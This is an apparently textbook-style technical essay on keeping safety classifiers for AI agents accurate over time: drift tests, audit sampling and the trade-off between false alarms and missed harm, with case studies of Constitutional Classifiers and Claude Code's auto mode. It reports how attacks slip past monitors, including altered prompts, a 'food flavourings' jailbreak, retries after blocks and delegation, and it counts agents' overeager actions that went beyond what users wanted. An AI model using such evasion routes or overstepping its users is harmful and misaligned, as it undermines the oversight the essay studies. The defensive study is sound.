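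A monitoring system can pass a flagged action to a more careful check before involving a person. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system for investigating computer intrusions, gives alerts to a language model that compares each suspicious item with its most similar known example and with harmless items of the same type. ProvAgent instructs the model to treat a mismatch as an anomaly only if the differing behaviour itself looks anomalous.

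The acceptable number of unnecessary checks depends on how much is lost with each one. In the simulated online service, Cao and colleagues' novelty monitor called for a repair in 83% of the deployments where conditions changed, about twice as often as the programs' own checks. It still preserved more of the service's value, unless each call lost the equivalent of more than 3.7 days of normal operation.

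## Detecting that a classifier no longer fits what it monitors

An outdated classifier keeps returning verdicts, so its developer has to look for the fault. The faults she can find depend on whether she has only the classifier's inputs and outputs, correct labels for some recent actions, or a fixed set of actions that she knows to be benign. Her tests can also be wrong. To distinguish their errors from the classifier's, "drift alert" here means a warning about the classifier, and "false alert" means a drift alert when nothing relevant has changed.

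### Comparing new traffic with old

The easiest tests to run need no labels. In a two-sample test, the developer keeps a sample from a period when the classifier worked well and checks whether recent items could plausibly have come from the same distribution. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) describes a version that pools the two samples and counts the old items whose nearest neighbour is also old. With 100 old and 100 new items from the same distribution, about 50 old items would have an old neighbour. If 90 do, the new items are clearly different. The paper uses the test to find hallucinations and machine-written text, but a developer could apply it to embeddings of an agent's actions (lists of numbers that represent each action's content).

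She can also compare the classifier's scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max over s of |F_recent(s) − F_old(s)|

Here F(s) is the share of items that score s or less. If 90% of old actions scored 0.2 or less and only 70% of recent ones do, D is at least 0.2. To choose an alert threshold, the developer runs the test on old data alone and sees how large D gets by chance.

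Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested online shift detection on four safety classifiers. Each test stream began with 500 harmless prompts and then switched to other material. In 86.8% of 800 runs, the alert came after the switch and a matching stream without a switch produced no alert. The other runs failed because of false alerts rather than missed changes.

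This result is only partly reassuring, because the new material was mostly harmful prompts. A classifier that gave them high scores was working properly, and the alert meant only that the traffic had changed. Leong also tried 22 prompts that an attack algorithm had altered until one of the classifiers scored them as safe. The KS test on that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because the scores looked like those of harmless prompts.

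A drift test's own reference set can also be too narrow. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and fiction, the false-alert rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on representative traffic brought it down to 2.6%.

Small changes are harder to detect. In Leong's simulations, the KS test needed about 20% of the traffic to change before it detected the change 80% of the time, so a new tool that accounts for one action in 20 might go unnoticed. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test is more sensitive, because it adds up small excesses over the old average μ:

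Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest score and k is a small allowance for chance. CUSUM gives an alert when S passes a threshold. It detected a 4% change, but only after about 930 items. On the mixed harmless traffic, it gave false alerts in nearly every stream in one experiment but was almost unaffected in another. Leong could not reconcile the two results.

### What unlabelled data can't show

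A test for changes in a classifier's inputs can raise an alert when the classifier is as accurate as before, for example if agents start writing scripts instead of short commands and the classifier handles both equally well. It is worse when false alarms increase and the test misses it, which can happen when a new policy allows behaviour that the classifier used to be right to flag. The inputs and scores may not change at all, so tests that use only those can't detect the problem.

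The flag rate is more informative about false alarms, but it has several possible explanations. In terms of the base rate b, the miss rate m and the false-positive rate f,

flag rate = (1 − m)b + f(1 − b)

Suppose that 0.1% of actions are harmful, and that a classifier misses 20% of those and flags 0.5% of benign actions. It then flags 0.58% of all actions. That rate would double if harmful actions rose from 1,000 to about 8,300 per million, if the false-positive rate rose to about 1.1% for everyone, or if new users accounted for 5% of benign actions and the classifier flagged 12% of theirs. Reviewing the flagged actions would distinguish the first case from the other two, because about 57% of flags would be correct in the first case and only 7% in the others. Breaking down the false alarms by user would then show whether new users caused the increase.

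She also needs to count flags over a long enough period. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) monitors a language model that makes decisions, comparing how often each decision occurs in a window of 50 with how often it usually occurs. If a classifier flags 0.4% of actions, 82% of windows that size would contain no flags. If the rate doubled, 67% would still contain none.

A classifier's average confidence is a poor indicator of whether it still fits what it monitors. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on a language model's embeddings, then added noise to imitate a model update. The classifier's performance fell to chance, but its mean confidence dropped only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. Sahoo and colleagues say the damaging noise rotates embeddings by about one degree, but by their own formula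 it would rotate an embedding with 896 dimensions by about 30 degrees. They also warn that real updates may behave differently. The experiment therefore shows that a failing classifier can remain confident, but not that small updates make classifiers fail.

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, try to estimate the errors themselves. They trained probes on the activations of Llama Guard 3, using examples labelled under the deployer's policy. The probes estimate the probability that each new verdict is wrong, without further labels. Flags and passes have separate probes because a wrong flag blocks something harmless, while a wrong pass misses something harmful. A rise in estimated errors among the flags therefore points to false alarms.

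Sandoval and Topcu tested this with two artificial streams of harmless items that Llama Guard blocked. The monitor raised an alert in all ten runs of each stream, typically once such items made up about 6% of the traffic. It also raised false alerts in 14 of 90 unchanged streams. In the tests for missed harm, a plain KS test on the scores detected every change the monitor did, slightly later but with no false alerts. All the changes were simulated. The probes also depend on the policy in force when the developer trained them, so a new policy would make them outdated too.

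Alert thresholds that work for one model may not work for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied rules developed on GPT-4o-mini to other models' conversations, some of which contained a planned change. A CUSUM rule detected 6 of 18 changes with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A simpler rule detected 11 changes with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but gave false alerts in 6 and 3 of the 12 unchanged conversations, respectively. A developer who keeps her old alert thresholds after a model upgrade runs a similar risk, although the paper tested the detection of changes in conversations rather than classifier errors.

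### Tracking errors as labels arrive

If people label recent actions, the developer can follow the error rate directly. A well-known algorithm for this is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) describes as the first to define separate levels for a warning and for drift. Applied to false alarms, it works as follows:

1. Take the labelled benign actions in order. After i of them, calculate p, the share that the classifier flagged, and its standard error s = √[p(1 − p)/i].
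2. Whenever p + s reaches a new low, store the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. If p + s rises above p_min + 2s_min, issue a warning and begin preparing a replacement classifier on new examples.
4. If p + s rises above p_min + 3s_min, declare drift, switch to the replacement and start counting again.

Because false alarms are rare, the developer should wait for a few dozen of them before starting step 2. Otherwise p_min could be zero, and the first false alarm would count as drift.

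DDM also detects drift more slowly after a long stable period, because the old data dilute the new. Suppose the false-positive rate has been 0.4% for 10,000 labelled benign actions and then doubles. DDM would need about 4,800 more actions, on average, to declare drift. If the rate had been stable for 100,000 actions, DDM would need about 11,000. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes the same weakness.

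Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, introduced ADWIN, a method that adjusts how much history it keeps. It cuts its record of recent results at different points and compares the averages on either side. If they differ by more than a threshold, it discards the older part. Bifet and Gavaldà proved limits on how often the method gives false alerts and how often it misses a change.

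Both methods can follow any error rate, but misses need their own count, because harmful actions are too rare to affect overall accuracy much.

A good test of these methods needs data with real dates. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) points out that most datasets for jailbreak detectors have none, and provides 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries dated between February and December 2023. The data can be used to study gradual change in chat, but not what happens when a company gives its agents a new tool.

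### Rerunning known benign cases

Before each release, a developer can run the classifier on a regression set, a fixed collection of actions known to be benign. This can reveal false alarms caused by a change to the model, prompt or policy before they appear in live traffic. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other parts of a deployment that can drift, including the retrieval system and the tools. A change to any of these is also a good reason to rerun the set.

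*RADE* (2026) recommends measuring the share of items whose outcome differs between consecutive versions:

D = P[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t assigns to item x. If the labels still match the current policy, each new flag on an action labelled benign is a false alarm, and each flag that disappears is a correction.

Comparing the versions action by action also gives stronger evidence than comparing their totals. Suppose the number of flags on the set's 2,500 actions rises from 10 to 20. If the new version flags the same ten actions plus ten others, all ten changes go in the same direction, which would happen by chance about once in 500 times. If it flags 20 actions that include none of the original ten, ten flags have disappeared and 20 have appeared. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

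Verdicts from a prompted monitor can also vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about a model whose measured rate of misaligned answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Two runs of the same model may differ, and so may two runs of the AI judge. The developer should therefore run the old version of the monitor twice before testing an update. If 12 of its 2,500 verdicts change between identical runs, 15 changes after the update are little evidence that the update had an effect.

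A test set of only benign cases can't expose a monitor that passes everything, because that monitor gets a perfect score. A monitor can end up passing everything by accident. Leong gave three reasoning models a limit of 16 tokens for their answers, and none returned a valid score in 100 attempts because hidden reasoning used up the limit. If the surrounding software treats an empty answer as "safe", the broken monitor will raise no false alarms. The developer should count invalid answers separately and add some known harmful cases.

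The test set also becomes less useful if she trains the classifier on the examples it got wrong. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a tool that detects drift in an agent's behaviour, added patterns from misclassified test prompts to its reference examples, and the paper acknowledges that this contaminates the test. *RADE* recommends adding a fresh set at each update, which helps with this problem and keeps the recordings recent.

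### Auditing flags and passes

A reviewer who reads every flagged item will see all the false alarms, but the misses are among the far more numerous items that the classifier passed. In the earlier auto mode example, the 17 misses were among 995,917 passed actions. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have a 16% chance of finding at least one miss, and would have to read about 160,000 to have a 95% chance.

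A reviewer is more likely to find harmful actions the classifier missed if she reads more of the actions that scored just below the threshold. If she reads one in ten of these and one in 1,000 of the rest, each miss she finds in the first group counts as ten when she estimates the total, and each miss in the second counts as 1,000. She still needs to sample the second group because misses can have very low scores. Sandoval and Topcu found that the harmful items missed in their data tended to receive confident "safe" verdicts.

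Audits should also follow a schedule instead of waiting for a drift alert. In two of Sandoval and Topcu's longer simulations, new kinds of harm arrived without setting off the monitor. Without an alert there was no audit, so nobody would have had labels to show whether the new traffic was harmless.

Reviewing flagged actions is easier than finding harmful ones the classifier missed, but when an action is blocked, the reviewer can't see what the agent would have done next. Its later steps might have shown, for example, that a folder it tried to delete was a temporary copy it had made itself. For actions that are easy to undo, the developer can run the classifier in shadow mode, where it records its verdicts without acting on them. The developer can also run blocked commands in a disposable copy of the system. Neither method works well for an email to a customer, and shadow mode would be reckless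 for a command that might destroy a database.

A fairly small sample can reveal a large rise in false alarms. Suppose the false-positive rate used to be p₀ = 0.4%, and the developer wants to notice if it doubles to p₁ = 0.8%. The number of randomly chosen benign actions she needs is approximately

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alert, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The developer needs a sample of about 2,500, of which the classifier would flag about 10 at the old rate and about 20 at the new rate. She would conclude that the rate had risen if it flagged 17 or more.

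She doesn't have to label all 2,500 actions. If harmful actions are very rare, nearly every action in a random sample is benign, so she only needs to read the flagged ones. Detecting a smaller rise takes a much larger sample, about 33,500 actions for an increase from 0.4% to 0.5%. The formula assumes she knows the old rate exactly. If she has to estimate it from an equally large sample, she needs about 5,900 actions in each sample instead of 2,500.

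She needs even more actions if errors cluster within sessions. If she takes 50 actions from each session and errors in the same session have a correlation of 0.1, she needs 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as many, or about 15,000. It is better to take one action from each of many sessions. Repeating the test also makes a false alert more likely. If she runs it every week with a 5% chance of a false alert each time, she has a 93% chance of at least one in a year, even if the classifier never changes. A sequential method or a stricter threshold avoids this.

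### Splitting the results

An overall false-positive rate can hide a new problem, just as it can hide a profession whose harmless work the classifier has always flagged too often. Suppose agents start using a new tool for 1% of their benign actions, and the classifier flags 20% of those. The overall false-positive rate rises from 0.4% to only about 0.6%. In a sample of 2,500 benign actions, the developer would find about 15 flags, fewer than the 17 she needs. But five of those flags would come from just 25 uses of the new tool. At the old rate, she would expect a flag on that tool in only about one such sample in ten.

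In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a malware detector flagged 0.09% of benign files built with familiar programming tools and 29.9% of those built with tools absent from its training data. In another of the paper's experiments, a malware classifier's AUROC never fell below 0.9986 over 14 months, yet a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of benign files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. AUROC measures only how well a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones, so it can stay high while more harmless items cross a fixed threshold.

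Some detectors of hijacked agents can't represent new tools. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a design that counts how often an agent calls each tool from the training data. A trajectory that uses only new tools becomes a list of zeros, whatever the agent did with them. The paper also lists detectors, such as TraceAegis and SentinelAgent, for which it found no test under any kind of distribution shift.

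Splitting monitoring results by user group can show whom the errors affect. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) monitors attacks on identity groups separately from general changes in online comments, because the general measure can dilute a change in those attacks. It also tracks missed toxic comments, but none of its five kinds of monitor tracks false alarms separately. A moderation system built this way might detect when it starts missing insults against a minority but not when it starts flagging that minority's harmless posts.

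Splitting false alarms by model version helps identify their cause. During a gradual release, the old and new versions of an agent often run side by side. If false alarms rise for both, the likely cause is something they share, such as a tool or a policy. If they rise only for the new version, the cause is probably the model, provided the company assigned users to the versions at random.

Checking more groups increases the chance of a false alert. With 20 tools and a 5% test for each, the chance of at least one false alert is 64%, so the developer needs a stricter threshold, such as 0.25% per tool. It takes about 2,500 uses of a tool to notice that its rate has doubled from 0.4%, so the developer may have to sample rare tools and small groups more heavily than their share of the traffic.

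### When only flagged items get labels

Flagged cases are easy to collect, so a developer may label only those and retrain the classifier on them. Even if every label is correct, these cases are a biased sample of what the classifier monitors.

Suppose agents commit 100 credential thefts and 100 quiet data leaks, and the classifier flags 80 of the thefts and 20 of the leaks. If the developer retrains on these flags, the examples labelled harmful will include four times as many thefts as leaks, although the two are equally common. If the developer also assumes that everything unflagged was benign, the other 80 leaks will enter the training data labelled harmless. The next version may then flag fewer leaks, which leaves even fewer correctly labelled ones for the version after that. Someone who reads only the flags would not notice this, and might even see precision improve.

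The false alarms can also distort the training data. In the auto mode example, if the developer labelled every flagged action, she would have about 4,000 benign actions and 83 harmful ones. The benign ones are useful hard negatives, but if she trains the new classifier only on flagged actions, it could learn that almost anything that looks suspicious is harmless.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied a related loop with an image classifier that labelled some of its own training data. The researchers began with 50,000 images in which the share of dogs was skewed, added 5,000 images per round and retrained the classifier each time. The skew in its predictions grew more when the classifier had supplied a larger share of the labels. Having people label the flagged items removes part of this problem, but when a developer treats unflagged items as benign, those labels still come from the classifier.

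A random sample of passed actions weakens the loop. If the developer labels 10,000 of the 995,917 passed actions, she can give each a weight of about 100 in training, so that together they represent all the passed actions. This restores ordinary benign behaviour to the training data. A sample of that size would usually contain none of the leaks the classifier missed, so she also has to get examples of those in other ways, such as by staging leaks herself.

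## Reducing false alarms and what it costs in missed harm

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the score at which the classifier flags an item. How much more harm it then misses depends on how much the scores of harmless and harmful items overlap.

### The limit of moving the threshold

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless items follow one bell curve and its scores for harmful items follow another, with the same spread but averages two standard deviations apart. It would score a random harmful item higher than a random harmless one 92% of the time. The middle column shows how many harmful items it would miss at different false-positive rates. The last column shows the same for a better classifier, whose averages are four standard deviations apart.

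| False-positive rate | Miss rate, averages 2 apart | Miss rate, averages 4 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 63% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 18% |

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful behaviour through. To reduce both kinds of error, the developer has to make the classifier's scores separate harmless from harmful behaviour more clearly, for example with better training data or better evidence about each item.

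In real monitors, the scores of harmless and harmful behaviour can overlap even more than in the first of these. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and benchmark, of which 239 were false. Raising each threshold just enough to remove the lowest-scoring 5% of alarms would have removed 12 false alarms and 15 genuine ones, about the same split as removing 27 alarms at random.

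Developers often decide first how many false alarms they will accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to screen requests to Claude and another to screen its answers, aiming to block help with chemical weapons. They tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. The false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound harmful.

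### Adding harmless examples that look harmful

A classifier that associates the word "exploit" with attacks needs training examples in which the word is harmless. Sharma and colleagues produced such examples, called hard negatives, from a constitution that lists both permitted and forbidden topics. Purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden, for instance, while high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals are permitted. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for all the topics, and the researchers varied these by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. They also added harmless material from contractors.

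An early prototype of the classifiers refused far too many requests. For the next version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of permitted topics, used more varied examples and reset the thresholds. In an automated test, Claude refused 95% of jailbreak attempts with the new classifiers and 14% without them. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The researchers consider permitted topics essential for limiting needless refusals, but they made the three changes together, so the result doesn't show how much the new topics contributed.

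The 0.38 points represent only about 19 conversations, so another sample could easily have given 0.2 or 0.6. The system also covered only chemical weapons. With the broader constitution from the team's earlier tests, the same method gave a false-positive rate of about 1.74%. Even the narrower system increased false positives more on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic, so a chemist would have noticed it more than the average user.

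Hard negatives reduce both false alarms and missed harm only if something in the input distinguishes the harmless cases from the harmful ones. If 100 users send the same request to find a flaw in some login code, and ten of them want to break in, the classifier can either flag every request and raise 90 false alarms, or pass every request and miss ten attacks. If the developer adds the 90 honest requests to the training data as hard negatives, the classifier will probably switch from flagging them all to passing them all. The developer will then see far fewer false alarms but may not notice the ten missed attacks.

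Adding recent traffic to the training data can fill gaps that appear after the original training, and a small amount may be enough. Feng and colleagues removed most of their monitor's false alarms in Swahili with only 20 Swahili conversations. But someone has to check the new examples first, so that harmful actions aren't added with a harmless label.

### Auto mode's two stages

A cascade can clear some false alarms before the system acts on them. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's auto mode in March 2026, it published error rates for the first stage alone and for the full cascade. Both stages used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the same prompt except for the final instruction, which was to lean towards blocking in the first stage and to reason carefully in the second. This overlap let the second stage reuse most of the first stage's processing.

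| | Benign calls blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Staged data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The benign calls came from Anthropic employees' ordinary work. The overeager actions were real cases in which an agent went beyond what an employee wanted. A model generated the data leaks for the test.

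The first stage would have blocked about 850 of the 10,000 benign calls, and the second cleared about 810 of those. When both stages have to flag an action before the system blocks it, the combined rates are

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

miss rate = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

Here f₁ and m₁ are the first stage's false-alarm and miss rates, and f₂ and m₂ are the second stage's rates on the actions that reach it. Anthropic's figures imply that f₂ was about 5% and m₂ about 11%, so the second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms but let through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. The second stage could not catch any action that the first stage had missed, which is why Anthropic tuned the first stage to miss as little as possible.

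Raising the first stage's threshold instead of adding a second stage would probably have missed more overeager actions. If the first stage's scores for benign and overeager actions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold high enough to flag only 0.4% of benign calls would have missed about 41% of overeager actions. The cascade missed 17% because the second stage could distinguish cases that the first could not.

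The 17% figure is very uncertain because it represents nine missed actions out of 52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it arose. If the first stage missed three or four actions, the second added five or six misses. A second stage of this kind can only add misses, so the miss rate certainly didn't fall, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

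The 52 actions also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test contains no overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic tuned the first stage on the same 52 cases, so its miss rate would probably be higher on new ones.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it might take approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt, but every fix it found made the classifier worse overall. Because requests can be ambiguous, stricter rules about consent would also block some actions that users meant to authorise.

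The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from a much larger sample, but that sample may not represent other users. Anthropic's employees work with its own infrastructure and know its product well. Other companies have different tools and may not have told the classifier which destinations to trust. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls include file reads and project edits, which never reach the classifier. If half the calls were of that kind, the false-positive rate among the actions the classifier did check would be 0.8%.

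A later post from Anthropic reports that at one customer, the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but the figure doesn't show how many of the denials were correct. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce the same 10% in harmless sessions of 26 checked actions each. These error rates now affect many more people, since interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by 12 November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

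### The second generation of Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied a cascade to chat. In the earlier system, one classifier read the request and another read only the answer. Attackers exploited this by having Claude call dangerous chemicals "food flavourings", which made the answer look harmless on its own. The new system judges each answer together with the request.

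The system's first stage is a linear probe on Claude's activations, which adds almost no computation because Claude produces the activations anyway. In a month of testing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. The system then combined the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so its false alarms may mainly affect scientists.

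The probe gives a new score after every token, so a long harmless answer has thousands of chances to cross the threshold. To prevent isolated spikes from causing false alarms, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe using scores averaged over 16 tokens. If one token scores 10 and the other 15 score −1, the average is about −0.3, well below a threshold of 2. Too much averaging would dilute the high scores from a short harmful passage, and performance did get worse with much longer windows.

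The next table compares the systems on cost, refusals and attacks. The attack figures are the number of strategies that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused | Successful attack strategies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
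| Cascade of two language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported to the final system's 0.05%. But 0.38% was a rise in refusals per conversation, while 0.05% is a share of queries. If each query has an independent 0.05% chance of refusal, a conversation with eight queries has a 0.4% chance of containing one, so the difference in units could account for the whole gap. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the earlier design, it refused 0.073% of queries, and the final system's rate is about a third lower than that. Two of the intermediate systems refused even fewer queries than the final system, whose clearest advantage is its low running cost.

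Anthropic also describes both figures as refusals of harmless queries, which the measurements don't establish. Sharma and colleagues counted additional refusals in a random sample. Cunningham and colleagues counted refused queries and do not report checking whether those queries were harmless. This probably makes little difference to the 0.38% figure, because requests for weapons are rare, but it could matter more for the 0.05% figure. If one query in 10,000 sought forbidden help and the system refused them all, a fifth of its refusals would be correct.

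Testers found too few successful attacks to establish that the final system misses less harm than the cascade of two language models. If the two were equally vulnerable, testers would still have about a 50% chance of finding at most one successful strategy in 198,000 attempts on the final system. The final system seems to have kept misses low while cutting costs, but one successful attack is not enough to estimate its miss rate.

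### Why more context can make a monitor worse

More context can help a monitor distinguish harmless items from harmful ones when their text alone is not enough. It can also distract or mislead the monitor, so the kind of context matters more than the amount.

Anthropic compared three versions of auto mode's classifier. The version that read everything, including the agent's explanations and the output of its tools, missed more of the overeager actions than the version that read only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic thinks the shorter record was easier to read and gave the agent less opportunity to influence the verdict. The third version read only the commands. It missed the fewest harmful actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. Including the user's messages therefore reduced false alarms but increased misses. Anthropic published no figures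 for these comparisons.

The classifier can still assess what commands do when explanations are left out. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can read the script because the agent used a command to write it. It can also block an agent from sending passwords to an outside address without knowing which web page suggested the transfer. Delegation is harder to monitor because when one agent gives work to another, the second agent's record shows the first agent's instruction as if it came from a user, so everything can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before handing over the work.

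By August 2026, Anthropic had started giving the classifier selected facts. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier receives the repository's current status. Before a push, the system checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Across two sets of these attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the set Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic published no new false-positive rate with these results, so we can't tell whether the new version also blocks more harmless work.

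Anthropic lets users edit a list of trusted infrastructure, which is another source of context for the classifier. Adding a cloud bucket to the list prevents false alarms about that bucket but can also let a harmful transfer through. If an agent copies customer records to a listed bucket that half the company can read, the classifier may not flag the transfer.

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, tested a judge with and without the agent's recent history. They gave 40 simulated office and programming tasks to Claude Sonnet and asked the smaller Claude Haiku to judge each step for safety violations. They tested monitors on 38 runs with a violation and 34 without.

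| Monitor | Violations detected | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, current step only | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Judge, with the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| SafetyDrift's own monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |

With the extra context, the judge detected two more violations and flagged three more safe runs. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that the history made the judge more likely to flag runs without helping it distinguish safe ones from unsafe ones. They may be right, but three runs are very little evidence, and the confidence intervals for the two false-positive rates overlap almost completely. The experiment shows that extra context doesn't reliably help, but it doesn't establish whether the context makes the judge worse.

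The labels are also doubtful, because they depend mostly on which tools and files the agent used. An agent that reads customer data, removes the names and then sends a summary by email is labelled as having leaked the data, because the labelling rules don't take the email's content into account. A judge that approved the summary would be right, but its verdict would be counted as a miss.

SafetyDrift's monitor tracks the most sensitive data and the most powerful tool an agent has used, then looks up how often runs of the same task type went on to a violation. The task type alone was almost enough to identify the violations, so the monitor's apparent success is weak evidence that a better use of history solves the problem. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks contained a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs and six of the other 157. Flagging every run of the first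 two types, without reading any actions, would have caught 97% of the violations and flagged 12% of the safe runs. That rule would be useless in an office where most agents send emails safely, because it would flag those runs too.

### Milder consequences

A developer can also make false alarms less disruptive without reducing their number, as auto mode does by letting the agent try again. Anthropic says that even a 0.4% false alarm rate would be a serious problem on long tasks if each false alarm ended the session.

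Letting the agent continue after a block also gives it more chances to carry out a harmful plan. If the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and the agent tries three independent versions of one, at least one version gets through 43% of the time. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, and the limit of three denials in a row stops an agent that keeps trying. The three attempts would also usually resemble each other, so the figure is probably lower, but it could still be well above 17%.

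Some of auto mode's checks only warn. A separate probe scans web pages, files and other tool output for planted instructions. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning but lets the agent read the material. The classifier does the same with suspicious results from finished delegated work. By August, Anthropic had also designed auto mode never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. A user with a good reason to take such an action must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

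The right response depends on the probability p that an action is harmful. Suppose a harmful action takes 1,000 minutes to repair and a needless block wastes ten. A needless warning wastes one minute, but the agent heeds warnings in only 60% of harmful cases. Warning is then better than doing nothing if 600p > 1 − p, or p is above about 0.17%. Blocking is better than warning if 400p > 9(1 − p), or p is above about 2.2%. So the system should allow actions below the first threshold, warn about those between the two and block those above the second.

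If the system could only allow or block, it should start blocking when the probability of harm reaches about 1%. The warning therefore adds some protection between 0.17% and 1%, where the system would otherwise do nothing. Between 1% and 2.2%, the warning replaces a block, which reduces interruptions but lets more harm through. A developer can use this scheme only if she can convert the classifier's scores into realistic probabilities, which requires an estimate of the base rate.

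Anthropic says that auto mode's 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for someone who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reviewed every action carefully. In a later study, though, auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers who approved commands by hand. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for important infrastructure.

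### Finding the false alarms that remain

Reviewed false alarms make good hard negatives, so a developer with thousands of unlabelled alarms and little time would like to read the likely false ones first. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, published in October 2026, presents a method for ranking alarms in this order without changing the monitor's decisions.

Positive-unlabelled learning trains a model on confirmed examples of one class and a mixture of unlabelled items. Here the confirmed examples are 40 safe trajectories that did not set off the monitor, and the unlabelled items are its alarms. But the monitor has selected both groups. If it flags every trajectory in which an agent sends an email, none of the 40 safe examples will contain an email. A model that compares alarms with those examples will repeat the monitor's mistake of treating emails as suspicious,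 and will put the harmless emails at the bottom of the list.

The method tries to correct for this in several steps:

1. It trains a separate classifier to tell the known safe trajectories from the alarms. This classifier learns what the monitor flags, which is different from what is unsafe.
2. It shifts the numerical representation of each safe example towards the boundary between the two groups, so that the example looks more like something the monitor might have flagged. It relies less on shifts that seem doubtful.
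3. It trains a model to rank safe examples above alarms, but reduces the penalty for ranking an alarm highly if that alarm might be safe.
4. It repeats the training from different starting points and teaches a final model the median ranking.
5. It adjusts that ranking using groups of similar trajectories.

A developer with time to review 5% of the alarms from each of the four combinations of monitor and benchmark could check 27 alarms in total. Using the new method, they would have found 22.67 false alarms on average over three runs. The best of eight earlier positive-unlabelled methods found 17, so the new method found 33.3% more. A small language model from 2024 that simply reread each trajectory found 18, so the new method found about 26% more than this simpler approach. A stronger language model might do better than the small one.

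About four of the 27 top-ranked alarms were genuine, so if the developer dismissed all 27 without reading them, she would turn those correct flags into misses. Reading them avoids that, but working through the likely false alarms delays her in reaching the genuine ones further down the list.

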